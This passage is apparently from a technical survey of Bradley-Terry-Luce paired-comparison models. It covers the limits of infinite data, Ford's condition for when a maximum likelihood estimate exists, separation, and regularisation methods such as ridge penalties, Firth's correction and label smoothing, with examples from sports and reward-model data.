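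Pukdee and colleagues ran a simulation in which the BTL model was true. They drew the winning responses from one distribution and the losing responses, independently, from another. A response's utility is then the logarithm of its probability among winners divided by its probability among losers, so a response three times as common among winners has utility log 3. The true utilities lay between -1 and 1, and they trained a small neural network on the comparisons. Its typical error (root mean square) fell from 0.242 with 128 comparisons to 0.098 with 131,072, while the average error in the fitted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points. The errors fell with more data, as the theory predicts, but the last fourfold increase reduced the typical error only from 0.102 to 0.098, a change smaller than the standard error. Sampling error may not fully explain the remaining error, because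 the loss is convex in the utilities but not in a network's weights, and training can stop short of the minimum.

### Two meanings of infinite data

The population loss assumes that n stays fixed while every pair is compared increasingly often. *Moment estimation in paired comparison models with a growing number of subjects* (2025) describes this as the standard setting and cites a 1988 monograph by David for its theory. Some evaluations of language models come close to it. For *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026) had 20 models answer 30 questions from each of four mathematics competitions, each question 80 times. A model beats another on a trial if it solves the question and the other doesn't, so each competition provides 2,400 comparisons for every pair, including ties. Chatbot Arena fits the setting less well because its pairs meet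 less evenly and new chatbots keep joining.

Much recent statistical work lets n grow too. If each of 1,000 players meets every other player once, there are 499,500 games, but each observed win fraction f(a,b) is still 0 or 1, and adding more players doesn't bring it closer to p(a,b). The law of large numbers can still apply across each player's 999 games, because the score equations use only the players' total wins. Simons and Yao (1999), in *Asymptotics when the number of parameters tends to infinity*, proved that the maximum likelihood estimate converges to the true utilities in this setting, provided that the ratio between the greatest and the smallest strength doesn't grow too fast.

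This needed a separate proof because, as Fang and colleagues explain, each new alternative adds another unknown utility, and classical large-sample theory assumes a fixed number of unknowns. Some familiar results do change. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (Yan, 2025) adds effects such as home advantage to the model and lets n grow with a fixed number of comparisons per pair. All the estimates converge to the true values. The limiting distribution is unbiased for the utilities but biased for the added effects, so a standard confidence interval for home advantage would be off-centre.

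The data used to train reward models often fit neither description, because a typical response appears in only one comparison no matter how large the data set gets.

### What the limit idealises

Siththaranjan and colleagues minimise the loss over all functions from A to the real numbers, although they note that in practice û may come from a restricted class such as neural networks. The recovery proof depends on this, since it begins by setting û equal to u. If the class doesn't contain u or a shifted copy of it, some divergence remains even with unlimited data. The same happens when the BTL model is false, because then no utilities reproduce the true probabilities.

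The limit also treats p(a,b) as fixed. If a chatbot wins 60% of its comparisons with a rival before an update and 80% after it, and half the comparisons fall in each period, its observed win rate converges to 70%, which was never the true probability. Fang and colleagues mention extensions in which the utilities vary over time.

Comparisons may not be independent when the same people answer repeatedly. Suppose 70% of raters always prefer a to b and the rest always prefer b. About 70% of a thousand answers from a thousand randomly chosen raters will favor a, but all or none of a thousand answers from one rater will. The comparisons of Hariri and colleagues are dependent because they reuse graded attempts. Each competition yields 456,000 comparisons from only 48,000 attempts, since each attempt is compared with attempts by 19 other models.

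Software that chooses each pair based on earlier answers also creates dependence. Schools that grade essays by comparison use such software to save teachers' time. In *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026) warn that adaptive choice can bias the estimates, but prove that a Bayesian version of the method, which combines the likelihood with prior beliefs about the utilities, converges if the software sometimes picks a pair at random. Independent answers are therefore sufficient for convergence but not always necessary.

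## When does the loss have no minimiser?

Suppose a beats b in all 20 of their comparisons. With d = û(a) - û(b), the loss is

L(d) = log(1 + exp(-d)),

which is 0.313 at a gap of 1, 0.0067 at a gap of 5 and 0.000045 at a gap of 10. The loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Zero is its *infimum*, the highest value that the loss never goes below, but no finite gap attains it. The loss therefore has no minimiser, and the maximum likelihood estimate does not exist. The score equation leads to the same place: a has to have 20 expected wins out of 20, which requires σ(d) = 1.

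An unbeaten alternative is the simplest case, but the loss can also lack a minimiser when every alternative has lost at least once. Suppose two chess clubs play a match and the first club wins every game. Within each club, every player has lost to some clubmate, so nobody is unbeaten. Adding the same positive amount to the utility of everyone in the first club leaves the gaps within each club unchanged and widens the gap in the winner's favour in every game between the clubs. This lowers the loss from any starting point, so no utilities minimise it.

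### Ford's condition

In 1957 the mathematician Lester Ford showed that the loss has a minimiser, unique up to an added constant, if and only if, for every split of the alternatives into two non-empty groups, each group contains an alternative that has beaten one in the other group. Bong and Rinaldo (2022), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, credit Zermelo with an earlier proof.

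The condition is easier to check on a graph that has an arrow from a to b whenever a has beaten b at least once. Ford's condition holds exactly when this graph is *strongly connected*, meaning that every alternative can be reached from every other by following arrows. Suppose that b cannot be reached from a, and let S contain a and everything that can be reached from a. No arrow leaves S, because its endpoint would be reachable too. So no alternative in S has beaten one outside S, and Ford's condition fails for this split. Conversely, if no alternative in one group has beaten any in the other, no arrow leaves the first group, so the graph is not strongly connected.

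Not every pair has to be compared. In the taste test, variations 3 and 4 were never compared with each other, but each won some comparisons with variation 1 and lost others, so a route runs from each to the other through variation 1.

The argument about the two clubs proves that the condition is necessary. If no member of T has ever beaten a member of S, raising all the utilities in S by the same amount lowers the loss if the groups have met and leaves it unchanged if they haven't, so in both cases there is no unique minimiser.

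For the other direction, suppose the graph is strongly connected, and take any utilities û that sum to zero. Let R be the difference between the highest and the lowest. Some route of wins leads from the lowest alternative up to the highest. A win costs

-log σ(û(winner) - û(loser)) = log(1 + exp(û(loser) - û(winner))),

which is always more than û(loser) - û(winner). Adding up these differences along the route gives exactly R, so the comparisons on the route cost more than R in total. The remaining comparisons cost something too, and hence

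L(û) > R/m.

Equal utilities have a loss of log 2. Any utilities with R greater than m log 2 have a higher loss, so they cannot be minimisers. The remaining utilities form a closed and bounded region, and the loss attains its minimum there because it is continuous. The minimiser is unique because the loss is strictly convex in the utility differences whenever the comparisons link all the alternatives, as Hunter proved.

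The bound on R is useful only for proving that a minimiser exists, because it is very loose. For the 372 comparisons in the taste test, it limits the spread of the utilities to 258, but the actual spread is 1.57.

### Missing and non-unique minimisers

Wu and colleagues describe the two ways Ford's condition can fail. A group may never have been compared with the rest, or it may have been compared but never preferred. They recommend analysing the two groups separately in both cases, but the loss behaves differently in each. If two chess leagues never play each other, and each league satisfies Ford's condition internally, the loss has infinitely many minimisers, because shifting every utility in one league by the same amount does not change the loss.

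Papers often say that the estimate "does not exist" in either situation, as Bong and Rinaldo do, but more data of the same kind can help with only one of them. If the second club has just been unlucky, it may win a later match, whereas more games within each league will never link the leagues.

Shared features can link groups of items that are never compared with each other. In an example from Li and Xu, four products differ in two yes-or-no attributes, and utility is a weighted sum of the attributes. Comparing the product that has neither attribute with the one that has both measures the sum of the two weights. Comparing the two products that have one attribute each measures the difference between the weights. Together, these comparisons determine both weights, and therefore all four utilities, even though no product in one pair is compared with a product in the other.

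Both defects can occur together. If a has beaten b and c, which have never been compared with each other, the utility of a diverges to infinity and the gap between b and c can take any value. Fitting a separate utility to each response in HH-RLHF would produce both defects, since most of its comparisons are isolated pairs with an unbeaten winner.

### The condition with unlimited comparisons

For the population loss, we use probabilities instead of results and draw an arrow from a to b whenever p(a,b) is above zero. Both halves of the proof carry over, and the lower bound on the loss becomes 2p_min R/(n(n-1)), where p_min is the smallest positive comparison probability.

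The condition is simpler under uniform pair sampling because every pair is compared. No group can be isolated, and a group with no chance of beating the others must always lose to them. The population loss therefore has no minimiser exactly when the alternatives can be split into two non-empty groups such that every member of the first is preferred to every member of the second with probability one.

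Under the BTL model with finite utilities, every comparison probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the population loss always has a minimiser. If the population loss has no minimiser, the model must therefore be false. The loss on a sample will then have no unique minimiser, however large the sample, because the upsets needed to make the comparison graph strongly connected never happen.

Four cases with three alternatives show how the condition works.

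| True preferences | Minimiser? | Utilities | Infimum of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| a always beats b and c, b always beats c | No | Both gaps grow without bound | 0 |
| a always beats b, b always beats c, c always beats a | Yes | All equal | 0.693 |
| p(a,b) = p(a,c) = 1, p(b,c) = 0.7 | No | a runs to infinity, gap between b and c tends to 0.85 | 0.204 |
| p(a,b) = 1, p(a,c) = 0.9, p(b,c) = 0.7 | Yes | a is 2.70 above b, b is 0.56 above c | 0.350 |

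The first row is what Siththaranjan and colleagues call the ideal case, in which answers reflect a strict utility ordering without noise. It is close to the worst case for maximum likelihood, because the loss tends to zero when any utilities in the right order are multiplied by a growing constant. The data therefore determine only the order of the alternatives. Li and Xu reach the same case by letting the scale of the noise shrink to zero. They point out that it violates the assumption, in Luce's derivation of the model, that every choice has a positive probability.

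The loss can have a minimiser even when every answer is certain, as the second row shows. The answers there form a rock-paper-scissors cycle, so the graph is strongly connected. Each alternative wins half of its comparisons, as expected under equal utilities.

In the third row, a is certain to beat both b and c, so the split between a and the other two breaks the condition. If the gap between b and c stays at 0.85, the log-odds of 0.7, and a is 1, 3 and then 5 units above b, the loss is 0.357, 0.227 and 0.207. As a moves further up, the loss approaches one third of 0.611, the entropy of the pair b and c, because only that pair of the three is uncertain.

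The fourth row is the same as the third except that c beats a one time in ten. This restores a route from b to a through c, which is enough to make every utility finite again. The preference for a over b is still certain, but its fitted probability is only 0.94. A minimiser can therefore exist even when one preference is certain. It fails to exist only when the items can be split into two groups so that every item in one is certain to be preferred to every item in the other.

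### Separation

The same failure occurs throughout logistic regression, where statisticians call it *separation*. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, take results on separation from the 1980s and translate them into paired comparisons. One looks for numbers v, one for each alternative, such that the winner's number is at least as large as the loser's in every comparison. If the comparisons link all the alternatives, there are three possibilities:

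- *Complete separation*: some choice of v puts the winner strictly ahead in every comparison. The loss tends to zero. The noise-free ordering is an example.
- *Quasi-complete separation*: the best choice of v puts the winner strictly ahead in some comparisons and level in others. The loss tends to a positive number, as in the third row of the table.
- *Overlap*: only equal numbers satisfy the requirement. This is Ford's condition, and a minimiser exists.

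In the graph of wins, v can never rise along an arrow. Following a loop brings v back to its starting value, so all alternatives on a loop have the same value of v. Complete separation therefore means that the graph has no loops, and overlap means that every alternative can be reached from every other by following arrows.

Butler and Whelan also work out which fitted probabilities the data still determine when there is no minimiser. If routes run both ways between a and b, the fitted p(a,b) lies strictly between 0 and 1. If the only route runs from a to b, it is 1. If there is no route in either direction, the data do not constrain it. Alternatives that can all reach one another form a *strong component*, and the finite utility gaps within a component depend only on comparisons between its members.

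*Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (Yan, 2014) gives an example. Object 1 beat object 2 twice and lost once, object 4 beat object 3 twice and lost once, and the only comparison between the two pairs was a single win by object 1 over object 4. Yan adds a small fraction ε of a win to each side of every pair that met, which makes the estimate finite. The utility gap between objects 1 and 4 is 2.4 at ε = 0.1, 4.6 at ε = 0.01 and 6.9 at ε = 0.001, and it keeps growing as ε shrinks. The gap between objects 1 and 2 approaches 0.69, the log-odds of their 2-to-1 record.

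### Accidents of small samples

In practice, the loss usually has no minimiser because there is too little data. Suppose a beats b with probability 0.95, which corresponds to a true utility gap of 2.94. The probability that b wins none of 20 comparisons is 0.95^20, or 0.36. It falls to 0.05 for 60 comparisons and 0.006 for 100.

Discarding the samples without an estimate biases the result downward. With 20 comparisons, the largest finite estimate is log(19/1) ≈ 2.94, from a record of 19 to 1, and this happens to equal the true gap. Every other finite estimate is too small, and the average of all the finite estimates is about 2.57.

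The problem occurs regularly in sports leagues. Yan cites the National Football League's 2007 and 2008 regular seasons, in which each of the 32 teams played only 13 others. In 2008 the Detroit Lions won no games, so their utility had no finite estimate. The problem is even more likely in college football, where hundreds of teams play only a few games each.

Ford's condition can be checked only after the comparisons are made, but someone planning a study would rather know in advance whether it is likely to hold. Let M be the odds that the strongest alternative beats the weakest. Simons and Yao showed in 1999 that if every pair meets equally often and M grows more slowly than the square root of n/log n, a minimiser exists with probability approaching 1 as n grows. Bong and Rinaldo note that the same argument works for any M that grows more slowly than n/log n.

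Their own theorem covers any schedule. It uses the curvature of the expected loss at the true utilities, in the direction where the loss is flattest:

κ = min over v of Σ_pairs (m(a,b)/m) × p(a,b)(1 - p(a,b)) × (v(a) - v(b))²,

where the entries of v sum to zero and their squares sum to one. If κ is at least 2 log(n)/m, Ford's condition fails with probability at most 2/√n. Two things make κ small. One is a schedule in which few comparisons link some group to the rest, and the other is lopsided pairs, for which p(1-p) is close to zero. Both make it less likely that the necessary upset occurs.

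For an even schedule, the requirement holds when m is at least (n-1) log(n) × (1+M)²/M. A single round robin among 1,000 players meets it if M is at most about 70, and the theorem then bounds the probability of failure at 6%. The true risk is far smaller, since even a player with a 1-in-71 chance of winning each game would lose all 999 with probability below one in a million. With 20 alternatives the bound is 45%, which is too weak to be much use. The theorem is mainly useful for showing how the schedule and the strengths combine. Bong and Rinaldo also apply it to sparse schedules, where M may grow almost as fast as nq/log n if each pair meets with probability q.

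Li and Xu prove a similar result for utilities that are weighted sums of features. A unique minimiser exists with high probability if m exceeds a constant times

B³ × μ × k^(3/2) × (log n)³.

Here B bounds the odds in the pairs that the study compares, k is the number of free weights, and μ measures how unevenly the questions cover the possible directions of the weights, with 1 as the ideal. Under this theorem, the probability of failure shrinks faster than 1/n, a much stronger guarantee than 2/√n. But the theorem requires a larger sample. Doubling B multiplies the required sample size by eight, while Bong and Rinaldo's requirement grows only in proportion to M when M is large. The theorem doesn't specify the constant, so it can't be used to calculate how many questions to ask.

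### Ties and home advantage

A model with extra parameters can lack a minimiser even when Ford's condition holds. Suppose each pair of teams plays once at each ground and the home side always wins. Every team has then beaten every other, so Ford's condition holds. But if the model includes a term for home advantage, the loss keeps falling as that term grows, so it has no minimiser. Butler and Whelan's check for such models treats each team as two items, one at home and one away, and alternates between the two kinds of information until nothing new follows.

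Ties need a parameter too. In one common model, the judge reports a tie when the two noisy impressions differ by less than a threshold, and the threshold has to be estimated along with the utilities. Gyarmati, Mihálykó and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluability of paired comparison data in stochastic paired comparison models*, found the exact condition for a unique estimate, which had been missing until then. It has three parts:

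- The data contain at least one tie.
- Every split into two groups has either a tie across it or wins in both directions.
- Some loop contains more wins than ties, where one follows wins from winner to loser and ties in either direction.

Without the last part, the threshold and the utilities could grow together. For this to happen, whenever the threshold rises by one unit, each winner's utility must rise by at least one unit relative to the loser's, and the utilities of tied alternatives can move apart by at most one unit. The changes in utility differences around a loop must sum to zero, which is impossible if the loop has more wins than ties.

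Three comparisons can satisfy every part of the condition. This happens if a beats b, b beats c, and a ties with c, even though c has beaten nobody. These data fail an older sufficient condition, which required the wins alone to form a strongly connected graph. In simulations with eight objects and only 8 or 16 comparisons, Gyarmati and colleagues found many data sets that fail the older condition but have a unique estimate.

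### Recognising the problem

Software rarely reports that a minimiser is missing. Butler and Whelan write that when an iterative method reaches its step limit, the usual reason is that some estimates don't exist. The symptoms depend on the method. In the opening example, where a wins every comparison with b, gradient descent on the gap d with a step size of 1 reaches about 6.9 after a thousand steps and 13.8 after a million. Newton's method adds 1 + exp(-d) at each step, so if it starts from zero, the gap is 11.2 after ten steps and still rising by about one per step. Zermelo's iteration sets the strength of an alternative with no wins to zero on the first pass, which makes its utility minus infinity.

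If the program stops because the loss has almost stopped changing, it reports an ordinary-looking estimate that depends on the stopping rule. A very large standard error is a sign that this has happened. For m comparisons of two alternatives with an estimated utility gap d, the standard error of the gap is 1/√(mσ(d)(1-σ(d))), which grows roughly as exp(d/2). If one alternative wins all 20 comparisons and the program stops at d = 10, the standard error is 33. Dividing the gap by its standard error gives 0.3, which a careless reader would take as no evidence of a difference. Yet two equal alternatives would produce such a one-sided record only about once in 500,000 sets of 20 comparisons.

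Testing for the problem before fitting is safer. For the plain BTL model, a unique minimiser exists exactly when the graph of wins has only one strong component, so the test is to compute the strong components. Butler and Whelan's algorithm finds every route in a number of steps proportional to n³, where n is the number of alternatives. Standard methods for strong components are faster, taking time proportional to the number of alternatives plus the number of arrows.

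After a round robin, the win totals are enough to determine whether the loss has a minimiser. It has none exactly when, for some k below n, the k alternatives with the most wins won every comparison with the rest. This happens if their combined wins equal the number of comparisons that involved at least one of them.

The test does not always take so little computation. In *ChoiceRank*, Maystre and Grossglauser (2017) estimate how people choose among links on web pages. They know only how many visitors arrive at and leave each page, not which links they followed. They explain that checking whether an estimate exists then takes more computation than finding it, so they add a prior that guarantees one.

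For models with features, a linear program can be used to check whether any weights never put a loser ahead of a winner and sometimes put the winner ahead. Li and Xu ran such a test, due to Konis, on each of the 3,000 simulated data sets in every setting of their experiments. When the test found such weights, they used the weights with the lowest loss inside a box that extended to 100 times the largest true weight. This makes the estimate finite, but how large it becomes along the direction in which the loss keeps falling depends on the size of the box.

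## What does regularisation change?

The box in Li and Xu's experiments forces the estimate to be finite when the loss has no minimiser. A more common remedy is to add a penalty that grows with the size of the utilities. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the *ridge penalty* and minimise

L(û) + (λ/2) Σ_a û(a)²,

where the analyst chooses the number λ > 0. L can be the loss on a sample or the population loss.

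This objective always has exactly one minimiser. We can show that at least one exists by comparing other utilities with all zeros, where the objective equals log 2. L is never negative, so the objective is at least (λ/2) Σ û(a)², which exceeds log 2 when the squared utilities sum to more than 2 log 2/λ. The remaining utility vectors form a closed and bounded set, and the objective is continuous, so it attains its minimum there.

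The minimiser is unique because the penalty makes the objective *strongly convex*. If each û(a) changes at a constant rate v(a), the second derivative of L is never negative, because L is convex, and the penalty adds λ Σ v(a)². The objective's second derivative is therefore at least λ Σ v(a)² for any rates v(a). The objective can't have two minimisers, because it would be lower between them. This proof doesn't need Ford's condition, or even a chain of comparisons linking all the alternatives.

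The penalty also makes the utilities sum to zero. Adding a constant c to every utility leaves L unchanged and changes the sum of squares by 2c Σ û(a) + nc². If the sum were nonzero, a small shift of the opposite sign would lower the objective. When two leagues never play each other, the same argument applies to each league separately, so their average utilities are equal even though no game supports that conclusion.

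With the penalty, the score equations become

Σ_b m(a,b) p̂(a,b) = K(a) - mλû(a).

An alternative with a positive utility now has fewer expected wins than it actually had, and one with a negative utility has more.

### The penalty as a prior belief

*Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons* (Varin and Firth, 2024) describes the ridge estimate as the most probable set of utilities under a Gaussian prior. Under this prior, the utilities are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero.

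Subtracting the penalty from the total log-likelihood makes λ the prior's precision, which is one divided by its variance. The loss L is instead an average over m comparisons, so here the precision is mλ. With 100 comparisons, λ = 0.01 corresponds to a standard normal prior. With 10,000 comparisons, the same λ corresponds to a prior with a standard deviation of 0.1. If λ stays fixed as m grows, the prior favours nearly equal utilities more and more strongly, so the penalty still matters in the infinite-data limit. Keeping the prior fixed requires reducing λ in proportion to 1/m.

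### One-sided answers and small penalties

Suppose a always beats b. The two utilities are d/2 and -d/2, so the objective is log(1 + exp(-d)) + λd²/4. Setting its derivative to zero gives

σ(-d) = λd/2.

The gap d is about 2.13 when λ = 0.1, 3.91 when λ = 0.01 and 5.83 when λ = 0.001, and the corresponding fitted probabilities that a wins are 0.89, 0.98 and 0.997. So λ determines the size of the gap, whose sign comes from the data.

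When the loss has a minimiser, λ matters much less. If a wins 70% of the time, the same three values of λ give gaps of 0.69, 0.83 and 0.85, compared with log-odds of 0.85. In general, the ridge estimate converges to the sum-to-zero maximum likelihood estimate, u₀, as λ goes to zero. Since u₀ minimises the loss and the ridge estimate minimises the loss plus the penalty, the ridge estimate's sum of squares is at most u₀'s. The ridge estimates therefore stay in a bounded region, and their loss exceeds the minimum by at most (λ/2) Σ u₀(a)², which goes to zero. Only u₀ attains the minimum among utilities that sum to zero, so the ridge estimates must approach it.

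When a always beats b, the gap grows without limit as λ approaches 0. For large d, σ(-d) is close to exp(-d), so the equation above becomes approximately d + log d = log(2/λ). The gap therefore grows roughly like log(1/λ), but falls below it because of the log d term. At λ = 0.000001, the gap is 12.0, while log(1/λ) is 13.8.

With more alternatives, the penalty also determines the direction in which the utilities grow. If every winner is far ahead, each comparison adds about exp(-gap) to the loss, so the smallest gap dominates. For a given sum of squares, the best utilities therefore make the smallest gap as large as possible, which defines the *maximum-margin direction*. In *Continual Learning in Linear Classification on Separable Data*, Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2023) proved that the ridge solution is log(1/λ) times the smallest vector that puts every winner at least 1 ahead, plus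 an error that grows only like log log(1/λ). They proved this for the loss exp(-gap) and expect it to extend to cross-entropy. Their theorem covers almost all data sets with continuous inputs, which leaves out the 1, -1 and 0 inputs of paired comparisons, but small cases are easy to check directly.

If three alternatives are strictly ordered, so that a always beats b and c, and b always beats c, then reversing the order and changing the sign of every utility gives the same problem. The minimiser is unique, so û(b) = 0 and û(c) = -û(a). The utilities are 2.57, 0 and -2.57 at λ = 0.01, and 4.34, 0 and -4.34 at λ = 0.001. They are evenly spaced whether the judge considers b almost as good as a or almost as bad as c. With four strictly ordered alternatives, the two outer gaps are slightly larger than the middle one, but as λ shrinks the difference approaches only log(4/3), about 0.29, while all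 three gaps keep growing.

If a always beats b and c, and b beats c 70% of the time, the gap between the utilities of b and c still converges to 0.85 as λ goes to zero. Only the position of a continues to depend on λ.

### Added games and other priors

A penalty can also take the form of invented results. Glickman (2026), in *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players*, considers a player who has won all five games against an opponent. Maximum likelihood gives this player a 100% chance of winning the sixth, but five games are too few to justify that certainty. One remedy is to add δ wins for each player in every pair. To choose δ, the analyst decides what the probability of a second win should be after a single win and no other information. This probability is (1 + δ)/(1 + 2δ), so choosing 75% gives δ = 0.5. The estimate after five wins is then 5.5/6,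 or 92%.

The other remedy adds a phantom player with utility fixed at zero and gives every real player ρ wins and ρ losses against it. This fixes the additive constant, which games between real players leave undetermined. Glickman's expansions show that both methods act like a ridge penalty when utilities are small. In the notation used here, λ is about δn/(2m) for added games and ρ/(2m) for the phantom. When utilities are large, the phantom's penalty grows only linearly, so it shrinks extreme utilities less than a ridge penalty does.

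Glickman tried all three methods on the 2,430 games of the 2025 Major League Baseball season. He chose the strength of each by cross-validation, which fits the model to some of the games and scores its predictions on the rest. This gave δ = 1.26, ρ = 40 and λ = 0.01. By the conversions above, δ and ρ are equivalent to λ = 0.0078 and 0.0082, so all three methods applied about the same amount of shrinkage. The utility of the Colorado Rockies, the weakest team, was -0.98 under maximum likelihood and between -0.58 and -0.64 under the penalties.

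Whelan (2017), in *Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons*, judges priors by four requirements for a fair rating system. The prior should treat all teams alike, give mirror-image results if wins and losses are swapped, and be a proper probability distribution. Including a team that hasn't played should also not change what the prior implies about the others. Independent Gaussian priors meet all four requirements, as does the prior that corresponds to adding a phantom player. A flat prior, which gives plain maximum likelihood, isn't a proper distribution. The prior that corresponds to adding games between all pairs fails the last requirement.

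The *Jeffreys prior*, a standard default based on the curvature of the likelihood, fails it too. With two teams, it gives a 25% chance that they split a two-game series. Adding a third team that plays no games lowers this chance to about 22%, going by Whelan's numbers.

The Jeffreys prior is a popular penalty, known as *Firth's correction*. It adds -(1/2m) log det(H) to the loss, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the n - 1 free utilities. With two alternatives, this is the same as adding half a win to each side. *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models* (Kosmidis and Firth, 2018) proves that the penalised estimates are always finite for a broad class of models that includes logistic regression, and that they shrink the fitted probabilities towards one half. In logistic regression, the penalty also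 reduces the bias of maximum likelihood in large samples.

In the earlier example of 20 comparisons with a true gap of 2.94, Firth's correction keeps every sample and raises the average estimate from 2.57 to 2.79. Meyvisch (2016), in *Evaluation of the Addition of Firth's Penalty Term to the Bradley-Terry Likelihood*, compared estimates with and without the correction for a large population of table-tennis players and found that a suitable MM algorithm approximates the corrected estimates well. According to Li and Xu, the main drawback is that the corrected loss is generally not convex.

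### Bounds, label smoothing and early stopping

Theoretical work often restricts every utility to lie between -B and B. Wang, Shah and Ravi (2019) point out in *Stretching the Effectiveness of MLE from Accuracy to Bias for Pairwise Comparisons* that the average squared error is infinite without a restriction, because one item may win all its comparisons. If B is a correct bound on the true utilities, the bounded estimate has the best possible worst-case squared error, up to a constant factor.

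But it is biased at the extremes. If an item's true utility is exactly B, its estimate can be too low but never too high. In their simulation, with 25 items between -1 and 1 and five comparisons per pair, the method underrated the best items and overrated the worst. Widening the bound from 1 to 2 greatly reduced the largest bias. They prove that widening the bound by any fixed amount lowers the worst bias from order 1/√(nk) to order 1/(nk), ignoring logarithms, where k is the number of comparisons per pair, while the squared error keeps its optimal rate. The analyst still has to know roughly how large the utilities can be.

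*Label smoothing* changes the answers instead of the utilities. Mixing in 5% reversed answers lowers a comparison probability of 1 to 0.95, and the utility gap becomes log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. Reversing an answer increases its loss by the original winner's utility minus the loser's, so smoothing by a fraction ε adds ε times that difference to the loss for each comparison.

Smoothing also distorts preferences that are not one-sided. For example, a probability of 0.70 becomes 0.68. Even if the original probabilities fit a BTL model exactly, the smoothed ones may not. With true utilities of 1, 0 and -1, the smoothed log-odds are 0.885 for each neighbouring pair and 1.68 for the outer pair, but under BTL the outer pair's would have to be 0.885 + 0.885 = 1.77.

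*Early stopping* ends gradient descent before it converges, without changing the loss. When a always beats b, the gap between their utilities grows like the logarithm of the number of steps, so the number of steps acts much like 1/λ. *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses* (2020) proves that when some set of utilities predicts every answer correctly, gradient descent converges to a direction if and only if the penalised estimates converge to that same direction when the penalty weakens.

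Before that limit, the gradient descent and ridge estimates can differ. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) compares them for any smooth convex loss, matching the ridge strength to the number of gradient descent steps. One estimated vector is between 0.585 and 3.415 times as long as the other, and the angle between them is at most 45 degrees.

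They also prove that stopping early can give much better probabilities. They assume that the logistic model is true and the answers are noisy, but that the model has enough parameters to fit every answer in the sample. With a well-chosen stopping time, the fitted probabilities approach the true ones as the sample grows. If gradient descent runs to convergence, the expected loss on new data is infinite. Their stopping time depends on the true parameters, which the analyst doesn't know, so the proof shows only that a good stopping time exists. They also assume Gaussian inputs, which paired comparisons don't have.

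The table shows the estimated utility gap when a wins all m comparisons with b.

| Method | m = 10 | m = 100 | m = 1,000 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | infinite | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| Standard normal prior (ridge with λ = 1/m) | 2.13 | 3.91 | 5.83 | infinite |
| One added win each way | 2.40 | 4.62 | 6.91 | infinite |
| Firth's correction | 3.04 | 5.30 | 7.60 | infinite |
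| Ridge with λ = 0.01 | 3.91 | 3.91 | 3.91 | 3.91 |
| Utilities between -2 and 2 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 5% label smoothing | 2.94 | 2.94 | 2.94 | 2.94 |

The effects of a fixed prior, a fixed number of added wins and Firth's correction all fade as the data grow. The estimates therefore converge to the true utilities if the BTL model is true, but if a preference is completely one-sided, the estimated utility gap still grows without limit. A fixed λ or a fixed smoothing rate keeps that gap finite, but introduces an error that more data can't remove. Fixed bounds on the utilities cause no lasting error if the true utilities lie within them.

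### Changes in the order

When every pair is compared equally often, the ridge penalty shrinks the utilities but preserves their order, which follows the Borda score. When some pairs are compared more often than others, the penalty can also change the order.

Suppose a has won 5 of 6 games against r, and b has won 80 of 100 against r, while a and b have never met. Maximum likelihood ranks a above b, estimating a's utility at log 5 = 1.61 above r's and b's at log 4 = 1.39 above r's. Under a standard normal prior, these gaps become 1.22 and 1.36, so b moves ahead. The prior affects a's estimate more because a has played only six games. The new ranking may be reasonable, since a record of 5 out of 6 is weak evidence that a is the better player.

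Added wins can have the same effect. Adding half a win each way to both of the pairs that met gives gaps of 1.30 and 1.37. This contradicts a theorem in which Yan states that adding ε of a win each way to every pair that met never changes the ranking when Ford's condition holds. The condition holds here because each of the two pairs has wins in both directions. The estimates converge to the maximum likelihood estimates as ε goes to zero, so a small enough ε preserves any ranking without ties.

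Adding wins to pairs that never met can also make the ranking depend on the size of ε. Yan applies this older method, due to Conner and Grant, to the four objects described earlier, where object 1 narrowly leads object 2, object 4 narrowly leads object 3, and object 1 has beaten object 4 once. Object 2 ranks above object 4 when ε = 0.1 but below it when ε = 0.5. When Yan adds wins only to pairs that met, object 2 ranks above object 4 for every ε tried, from 0.001 to 2.

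Real schedules also produce such reversals. Baseball teams play opponents in their own division more often than other teams. In Glickman's results, the Toronto Blue Jays are just ahead of the Philadelphia Phillies under maximum likelihood, 0.347 to 0.344, but behind them under all three penalties.

### Finite but uninformative estimates

Li and Xu object that a finite estimate need not be informative. If the answers are separated, the likelihood keeps rising in some direction, and the strength of the regulariser largely determines how far the estimate goes in that direction. They prefer to ask how many answers make the plain maximum likelihood estimate finite. The strict ordering of three alternatives supports their objection. A reader who sees utilities of 2.57, 0 and -2.57 could easily conclude that the judge had revealed two equal differences in preference, rather than only an order.

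Regularising can still be justified because it improves prediction. Varin and Firth simulated tournaments with 20, 40 or 60 players, fitted the utilities to the early rounds, and predicted the later ones. They used Thurstone's model, which gives nearly the same fits as Bradley-Terry-Luce. With 20 players and few rounds, maximum likelihood predicted worse on average than a naive forecast that gave the first-named player a 58% chance in every match. Firth's correction predicted better than maximum likelihood in most settings, but it too sometimes did worse than the naive forecast. A ridge penalty tuned to the data gave the best predictions throughout.

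The results were similar for 28 seasons of English Premier League football (10,640 matches). After 10 or 15 weeks of a season, maximum likelihood very often predicted worse than a forecast based only on the long-run shares of home wins, draws and away wins. Firth's correction predicted better than maximum likelihood in every season and for every amount of training data, and the ridge penalty usually did better still.

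These results answer part of the objection, because the data can help to choose the penalty. Varin and Firth take pairs of comparisons that share a player and count how often that player won both or lost both. If the players are about equal, this happens half the time. If they differ widely, it happens more often, because strong players tend to win both and weak players tend to lose both. Let τ be the share of such matching results minus the share of split ones. The estimated precision of the prior is then

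(1 - 2s)/s, where s = sin(πτ/2).

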